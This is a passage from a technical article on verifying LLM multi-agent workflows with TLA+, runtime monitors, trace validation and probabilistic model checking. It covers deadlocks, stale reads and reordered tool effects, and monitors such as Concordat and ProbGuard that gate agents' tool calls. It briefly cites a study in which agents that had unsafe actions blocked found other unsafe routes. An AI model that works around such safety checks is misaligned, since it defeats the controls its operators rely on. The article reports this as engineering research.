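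The episodes that ran out of time are failures of progress. When the philosophers took turns instead of acting simultaneously, Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of episodes. In those episodes, Claude's agents chose to wait on about 36% of their moves. No philosopher ever held two forks, and none put a fork down, although the rules always allowed them to release one.

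Newer LLMs also deadlock. In their later experiment, Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 30 episodes with five philosophers for each LLM. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates don't show whether LLMs are improving, because the game had changed. The philosophers took turns in random order, the episodes lasted only five rounds, and running out of time no longer counted. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked in *DPBench* when the agents took turns, so GPT-5.4's 53% is probably due at least in part to the new setup. All four LLMs now have successors, for which Hasan and BusiReddyGari give no results.

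### Checking channels, checking positions

Engineers have several ways to secure more than a prompt does:

| Method | Conformance | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Check each operation against the topology | Excludes undeclared operations, but not a wrong order | Not secured |
| Track each agent's position | Secured for coordination steps | Not secured |
| Run all coordination in code | Secured | Depends on LLM calls returning and a fair scheduler |
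| Compare recorded runs with the specification | Confirmed for those runs | Confirmed for those runs |

TraceFix's monitor is of the first kind. It accepts any sequence of operations that the topology permits. The coder is permitted to acquire both the repository and the server, so the monitor accepts those two operations in either order, and the circular wait remains possible.

A monitor that tracks positions keeps a copy of each agent's `pc` and permits only the operations that the PlusCal code has at that point. For the coder, it would need a table like this:

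```
position        permitted operation     next position
needRepo        acquire repo            needServer
needServer      acquire server          runTests
runTests        release both            Done
```

If the coder requests the server first, the monitor rejects the request. It can do this without checking the other agents because PlusCal lets the processes' steps interleave in any order. If each agent follows its own table, and the locks and queues work as the macros describe, the specification allows the combined run.

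A single label can cover several operations that a running agent performs separately. In the repaired survey workflow, the writer reads "accept" and sends "finished" in the same step. A real writer makes two tool calls and might stop between them, leaving the analyst waiting. Either the runtime has to combine the two calls into one, or the author has to split the label and run TLC again.

Sikaroudi's Python library Concordat tracks positions and, on each turn, shows the LLM only the tools that are legal in the current state. It rejects any other call before it takes effect. In the airline tasks, agents under Concordat never changed a booking without a "yes", but this was guaranteed because the same keyword test allows the changes and counts the violations. The more informative result is that the restriction had little effect on task success. With Haiku, Concordat's agents succeeded in 105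 of 128 runs, against 112 for the standard agent. With GPT-4.1, they succeeded in 22 of 50 tasks, against 20. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Concordat also rejects a protocol if some state has no route to a final state. This rules out dead ends for a single agent, but two agents whose protocols both pass can still deadlock by waiting for each other, so the test doesn't replace TLC. *XFlow* (2026) compiles a protocol for several agents into a runtime that controls when each tool is available and keeps an auditable record of state changes.

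No monitor of this kind can make an agent act. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if a run has complied with its temporal specification so far, any tool call the enforcement layer allows keeps it compliant. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress, because the agent may never make another call.

A refusal may cause an agent to stop. Haiku failed 13 runs under Concordat in which the standard agent had succeeded, and in 11 of them it handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. In a team, an agent that gives up like this leaves the others waiting. Sikaroudi added three sentences to the prompt, telling the agent to restate the change and ask again. GPT-4.1 then handed fewer customers to a human than the standard agent did, although nobody tested it without the added sentences.

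Other systems build such advice into the monitor. *PolicyGuide* (2026) stores the agent's position in a workflow graph and returns guidance on the first missing step if the agent tries to change something too early. *MENTOR* (2026) checks each proposed tool call against formal requirements and guides the agent towards those it hasn't met. With this help, small open-weight LLMs complied with procedures better than proprietary LLMs without it. Such guidance is a sensible addition to a deadlock-free protocol, because the specification guarantees there is always a next step to recommend.

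### Coordination in code and its cost in flexibility

A stricter solution is to take coordination away from the LLM. *LLM-as-Code* proposes that ordinary code should run the workflow and call the LLM only where the task needs judgement, such as writing a summary or deciding whether a check has passed. In the survey workflow, code would fetch the draft, ask the LLM for a verdict and send the answer, so the LLM could not use the wrong channel or fail to reply.

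*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* comes with a Python implementation of this approach, ZipperGen. It runs each agent's derived program in its own thread and treats LLM calls, tool calls and human decisions as functions with typed inputs and outputs. Every branch and loop has one agent that decides it, and the generated code sends that decision to the other agents involved, so none of them waits for a message from a branch that the workflow didn't take. The Lean proof checker has confirmed the proof that the derived programs match the description and can't deadlock.

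Conformance then holds by construction, apart from errors in ZipperGen itself. Progress is still an assumption, because the correctness proof covers only runs in which every loop ends, and the paper doesn't claim that the scheduler treats agents fairly. The LLM calls also have to return. These conditions are much easier to meet than getting an LLM to obey a long prompt, since a timeout handles a hung call and a counter ends a loop.

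Such control can reduce the number of runs that finish their work. TraceFix's mediator had the lowest rate of deadlock and livelock, but only 44.7% of its runs met every objective, compared with 81.5% under the topology monitor. At least half of the mediator's runs missed at least one objective without any deadlock or livelock. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator cannot adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly, so it leaves the remaining objectives unfinished. An agent under the topology monitor can try something else.

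Part of this downside comes from the protocols rather than from enforcement itself. A mediator can handle a failed build if the protocol has a branch for it. But each such branch enlarges TLC's search, and TraceFix's repairs sometimes removed retries because TLC was running out of time. Removing branches to get a specification through TLC can therefore make a mediator less useful.

Another remedy is to let an LLM write a new workflow when the old one no longer fits. ZipperGen allows this at run time and validates the new workflow before executing it, so the guarantee against deadlock still applies. In a small test with arithmetic tasks, GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten cases, but four of the workflows computed the wrong answer. Three smaller or older LLMs never produced a valid workflow in eight attempts.

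How much enforcement reduces agents' performance in general is still unclear. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They point out that this finding, known as the verifier tax, rests on that study alone. Sikaroudi found no significant drop in performance, but the restrictions in that experiment were simple, and an agent that was refused could always continue legally by asking the customer again. TraceFix's mediator gave agents no permitted way to continue when a tool failed. Whether agents have such an option probably matters more than how strict the enforcement is.

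### Checking recorded runs

If a team doesn't want to rebuild agents that already run, it can at least test whether they conform to the specification. *Trace validation* does this by comparing a log of a real run with the specification. Cheng and colleagues have LLM agents insert logging code at the places that correspond to TLA+ actions. Each log entry records the action's name and the values of the relevant variables, and TLC then checks, one entry at a time, whether the specification allows the logged steps.

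For the survey workflow, it would be enough to record the contents of the four queues after each step, because every step changes at least one of them:

```
Replay ==
    /\ i <= Len(Log)
    /\ Next
    /\ <<requests', figures', drafts', verdicts'>> = Log[i]
    /\ i' = i + 1

NotThroughYet == i <= Len(Log)
```

The counter `i` starts at 1, and `Replay` takes the place of `Next`. TLC checks `NotThroughYet` as an invariant, with the deadlock check off. If the invariant fails, TLC has reached the end of the log, so the specification allows the whole run. If it holds, some entry in the log doesn't fit the specification.

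Agents that coordinate through a monitor are easy to log, because one program handles every send, receive, acquire and release in order. Without a monitor, the order of events on different machines may be uncertain. Cheng and colleagues record when each operation in a concurrent program began and ended, then search for an order consistent with those intervals.

Checking a whole log gives a single pass or fail, with little information about the parts after the first mismatch. The SIGOPS article describes a finer method that cuts the log into windows, each containing an action and the states before and after it. TLC checks each window separately, and each action gets its own pass rate. If an action has no windows, the recorded runs never exercised it. In one test, an operation for upgradeable read locks had no windows because the program had not used one during the recording. In the survey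 workflow, logs in which every reviewer accepted the first draft would have no window for "revise".

A log can also fit the specification when the system has deadlocked. Suppose the real analyst shuts down after ten minutes without a request, but the specification doesn't include this shutdown. If a review takes longer than that, the writer then asks for new figures and gets no answer. The log ends there, and TLC accepts it because the specification allows every recorded step. The remedy is to require that `AllDone` is true at the end of each log, and to investigate every log that ends earlier.

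Antithesis set a high standard for this kind of evidence by refining its specifications of two Raft libraries until every test run conformed. A team with LLM agents could do the same, but it would need to record new logs whenever it changed the LLM or a prompt. This is because the logs, unlike TLC's verdict, depend on which LLM acts as the reviewer. It therefore makes sense to keep checking in production. *AgentLTL* (2026) can check sequences of tool calls against temporal formulas during or after a run.

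*AgentRFC* works in the opposite direction and replays TLC's counterexamples against live implementations of agent protocols. It runs TLC separately for each invariant, so that the first violation doesn't hide the others, and saves each counterexample as a file that a test program can follow. For the survey workflow, the test program would replace the reviewer's LLM with a stub that returns "revise" and check whether the analyst answers the second request. This covers the revision path immediately, even if the real reviewer rarely asks for a revision.

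## Failures a deadlock-free workflow can still have

Agents can follow a deadlock-free specification exactly, finish their work and still produce a wrong result. TLA+ can express some of these failures, but a specification limited to locks and channels leaves them out. TLA+ cannot express other properties, such as how often a workflow stalls.

### Data that changes during generation

Khan gives the example of a travel workflow. One agent reads the trip date, 14 June, from a shared record and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June. No agent had to wait and every message arrived, so the checks for deadlock, locks and queues all pass.

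Khan's TLA+ specification divides each operation into three phases. The agent reads some cells of shared data and the list of available tools, generates text, and then writes its result. A log records every finished operation, and its length serves as the clock. On this basis Khan defines four anomalies:

| Anomaly | Condition |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | Between an agent's read of a cell and its own write, another agent writes a different value to that cell |
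| Phantom tool | The tool an agent plans to use is on the list when it reads, but gone when it writes |
| Causal cascade | An operation stands although the system has undone an earlier operation it relied on |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues two or more writes, and they take effect in a different order |

Stale generation looks like this in TLA+, where `h` is the log and `\E` means "there exists":

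```
StaleGeneration(h) ==
    \E i, j \in 1..Len(h) :
        /\ h[i].agent /= h[j].agent
        /\ \E c \in h[i].read_set \cap h[j].write_set :
              /\ h[i].read_time  < h[j].write_time
              /\ h[j].write_time < h[i].write_time
              /\ h[i].read_values[c] /= h[j].write_values[c]
```

TLC found a counterexample for each anomaly in a very small model. The one for stale generation needs two agents, one cell and five states:

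| State | What has just happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet; the cell is empty | 0 |
| 2 | Agent 2 reads the cell and finds it empty | 0 |
| 3 | Agent 1 begins its own operation | 0 |
| 4 | Agent 1 writes `v1` to the cell | 1 |
| 5 | Agent 2 writes its result, still relying on an empty cell | 2 |

Agent 2 read the cell at time 0, agent 1 changed it at time 1, and agent 2 wrote at time 2. The value agent 2 read was current at the time, so a guarantee that agents always read current data would not have prevented the failure. Khan confirmed this with TLC, which found the same five-state run in a model with that guarantee.

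A PlusCal specification can include stale generation with one extra variable, which records whether each agent's information is still current:

```
variable current = [a \in Agents |-> FALSE];
...
read:
    current[self] := TRUE;
write:
    assert current[self];
    current := [a \in Agents |-> FALSE];
```

The LLM generates its text between the two labels. Each write makes every agent's information out of date, and TLC reports an error if an agent then writes without reading again. This test is slightly stricter than Khan's because it reports an error even if the other agent's write left the value unchanged. A version number would also work, but it would grow without limit, so it would need a bound.

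A lock prevents stale generation only if the agent holds it from the read to the write, including the minutes of generation in between. A common fix for deadlock, used in the repair of task 6H, is to release each lock before taking the next, which rules out a circular wait. But if the agent later relies on something it read under the first lock, this fix may replace the deadlock with a stale read. TLC can't detect that problem if the specification leaves out shared data.

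Agents can instead work without locks and check at each write whether anything they read has changed. If it has, the agent starts again. No agent waits, but a slow agent can starve in the retry loop.

### How often it happens

Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads with GPT-4o, an older model:

| Workload | How the agents share data | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | The planner writes a plan, then the executor reads it | 1% |
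| Triage | A reporter, a triager and an engineer work on one ticket, with overlapping reads | 35% |
| Edit-review | Both agents read the document before either writes | 100% |

Khan designed the edit-review and plan-execute workflows to produce the two extremes. The order of turns in edit-review guarantees a stale read, while the strict sequence in plan-execute almost rules one out. Only the triage figure depended on what the LLM did, and it applies only to that pipeline.

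In a second set of sessions, locking eliminated stale generation from all three workloads. Checking at each write reduced it in triage from 33% with no protection to 3%. In the remaining stale sessions, the triager read the ticket and handed it on without writing to shared data, so no check took place. Locking raised the cost of a triage session by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the cost of checking was too small to detect in the same comparison.

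Khan also tried six workflows modelled on published framework examples and not designed to fail. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one workflow with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. It was also absent from the 600 MAST traces that Khan could convert, about half of the public data set. A team should therefore expect stale generation only if its agents change data in a shared workspace.

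### Lost updates and reordered effects in real software

Users of ByteDance's deer-flow reported that a to-do list was visible while the agents worked but disappeared when the run ended. The application stores its shared state in LangGraph, which by default keeps only the last value written to each key. A later step returned an update with an empty to-do field, which erased the list. Khan reproduced the loss of two to-do items, and both survived when a function merged the old and new values.

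That fix then conflicted with another component, which declared the same key with a different type, and removing the fix brought the fault back. Khan classes the fault as a lost update, which is more basic than stale generation. Letta, which gives agents shared memory, has the same weakness. When Khan had four agents add to one block of memory in six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions were lost.

Tool effects can also go wrong within a single agent's turn. LangGraph's `ToolNode` runs all of an LLM's tool calls from one turn at the same time. Khan gave agents five tools that have to run in order: create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. The tools were simulated, each with its own delay.

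GPT-4o mini requested several calls in one turn in all 30 runs, and the calls took effect out of order in 22. In some cases, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Llama 3.2 requested several calls in one turn in three of 30 runs, two of which went wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call at a time. Because the delays were artificial, the rate of 22 in 30 can't be used to estimate how often the fault occurs in real deployments. The difference between models is more informative, since a team could introduce the fault just by switching models.

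The transcript does not show the fault, because in all 33 turns with several calls, LangGraph listed the results in the order of the requests, whatever order the effects occurred in. Trace validation based on such a transcript would accept the run. When Khan made `ToolNode` run the calls one after another, the effects occurred in the right order in all 33 turns.

TLA+ can express this fault easily. The specification needs a separate process for each tool effect and an invariant such as `trafficOn => databaseReady`. If the specification represents the whole turn as `skip`, TLC cannot detect the reordering.

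### If the same input gave the same output

Khan assumes that an LLM call is deterministic, so what an agent writes depends only on the values it read and the tools it could see. Real LLMs' output isn't fully repeatable, even with random sampling switched off. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal come closest to meeting this assumption, because they log a workflow's history and replay it deterministically after a failure.

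Most of Khan's results hold without the assumption. The TLA+ specification lets an agent write any value, much as an `either/or` would, so the counterexamples and the proofs about prevention also apply to an LLM that answers differently every time.

With an LLM agent, we cannot be certain whether a stale read changed the outcome. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same input, one rerun with the up-to-date value would be enough to tell. But an LLM's second answer may differ or match by chance, so we can only estimate the probability of a different decision. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 100 reruns. For the same reason, a run in which the stale value did no harm is weak evidence about the next run.

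Even a repeatable stale read may not matter, because the agent may ignore what it read. Khan gave agents from the recorded sessions the value they had missed and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's changed in none of 100, because it wrote its text without needing the earlier one. Every edit-review session contained a stale read, but only 43 of the 143 stale reads in those sessions affected a decision.

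### Correct answers and consistent runs

Wayne points out that nobody has a formula for some requirements, and the correctness of an LLM's answer is usually one of them. A specification can still model what happens after a wrong answer. If it uses an `either/or` to make the writer's draft sound or faulty, TLC can check that no faulty draft is published without going through the reviewer, but it can't check whether the reviewer will notice the fault.

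Checking that a workflow gives consistent results requires comparing runs, but TLC checks each run by itself. Wayne's *Breaking the limits of TLA+ model checking* gives the example of four threads that each add 1 to a shared counter, reading and writing it in separate steps. A single run that ends at 3 refutes the claim that the result is always 4, but showing that the program gives inconsistent results takes two runs with different final values. A property that relates several runs is called a *hyperproperty*. For agents, an example is that a loan application gets the same decision whichever agent starts first.

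*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gets around this for some hyperproperties by using *self-composition*, in which one specification contains two copies of the system and an ordinary property compares them. This makes the search much larger. Wayne's counter has 755 states, and the doubled version has more than 100,000. Two copies of the seven-agent survey workflow could have up to 59 trillion states.

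When an LLM agent workflow is self-composed and each copy has its own `either/or` for the reviewer's verdict, one copy can accept while the other rejects, and TLC reports an expected disagreement. The comparison becomes useful if both copies receive the same verdicts, because any remaining disagreement must come from timing. This requires Khan's assumption again, and it doesn't show how often two real runs would agree. Yavuz (2026), in *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products*, notes that Lamport and Schneider treat only hyperproperties without probabilities.

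### How likely a stall is

TLA+ classifies each state as possible or impossible, without assigning it a probability. It also can't check an average response time because, as Wayne explains, any single slow run could be an outlier.

With weak fairness alone, TLC reports that `Termination` fails for the survey workflow because the endless-revision cycle is possible, however unlikely it is. Suppose the reviewer accepts each draft with probability 0.8, independently of the earlier ones. The probability of *n* rejections in a row is then 0.2^*n*, which is about one in ten million for ten drafts and approaches zero as *n* grows. The cycle therefore has probability zero, and the expected number of drafts is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

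TLC reports the same failure for the original workflow, whose analyst stops after one request. That workflow gets stuck whenever the reviewer rejects the first draft, which happens in 20% of runs. The other workflow practically always finishes, but `Termination` doesn't distinguish the two.

The fraction of states or paths that fail in a model can differ greatly from the probability that a run fails. In Wayne's four-thread example, about three quarters of the possible end states have a wrong total, but when he ran the program in C++, only about 0.1% of runs did. The probability of deadlock between the coder and the tester also depends on timing. After one agent takes its first lock, the workflow deadlocks if the other agent takes its own first lock before the first agent takes its second. If the two steps are equally likely to come next, half of all runs deadlock. If the other agent's step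 comes next only 1% of the time, 1% of runs deadlock. Even at that rate, a team that runs the workflow 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one deadlock.

### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker works on a state graph in which the steps have probabilities. In the simplest kind, a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the steps leaving each state add up to 1. Here is the reviewer in the language of PRISM, a widely used checker:

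```
dtmc
module reviewer
    s : [0..1] init 0;      // 0 = under review, 1 = accepted
    [review] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=0);
    []       s=1 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "drafts"
    [review] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The query `P=? [ F s=1 ]` returns the probability that the reviewer eventually accepts, and `R{"drafts"}=? [ F s=1 ]` returns the expected number of drafts. Both values come from equations with one unknown per state. If *x* is the probability of eventual acceptance, then *x* = 0.8 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 1. If *e* is the expected number of drafts, then *e* = 1 + 0.2*e*, so *e* = 1.25.

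A *Markov decision process* gives probabilities to some choices and leaves others open. This suits agent workflows, where the reviewer's verdict can have a probability while the order in which the agents act stays open, as in TLA+. The checker then finds the highest and lowest probability that a property holds over all orders. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses another checker, Storm, to compute the exact probability that a property holds when an LLM makes a series of decisions, each based only on the current state.

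These tools don't replace TLC. PRISM has no arrays, so a specification with several queues is painful to write. Wayne works around this by exporting the state graph from TLC and adding the probabilities in a Python script.

Getting the probabilities is harder, because a team has to estimate the reviewer's 0.8 acceptance rate from recorded runs. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) covers models that accept a range for a probability instead of a single number. If the acceptance rate lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the expected number of drafts lies between 1.11 and 1.43.

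Whether the reviewer's decisions on successive drafts are independent matters even more than the exact acceptance rate. Suppose the reviewer never accepts a draft on 2% of topics and accepts 82% of drafts on the rest. It still accepts about 80% of first drafts overall, but 2% of runs never end. A team that measured only first drafts could not distinguish this reviewer from one that accepts each draft independently with 80% probability.

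*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns such a model from an agent's own runs. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The method reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination follows another. In the recorded runs, the agent went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. The method adds 1 to the count of every physically possible step, so that a step missing from the recorded runs doesn't get probability zero.

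While the agent works, PRISM supplies the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If that falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and a threshold of 0.9, the results were:

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |
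| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The right threshold depends on the application. In a driving simulator with no LLM, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, but a threshold of 0.5 flagged 75% of safe runs.

Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. They would have needed between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the household estimates were within ten percentage points of the true values. The monitor was still useful, since a warning can help even if the probability estimate behind it is rough. Showing that a workflow stalls in fewer than 1% of runs would require far better data.

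A Markov chain model can still be wrong with unlimited data if its states leave out something that affects the agent's next step. The model assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, but a reviewer with three rounds of objections in its context may judge the next draft more harshly. Adding the number of rounds to the state would fix this, but each round would then need its own estimate, and few runs reach the later rounds. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, only about eight runs in a thousand reach a fourth draft.
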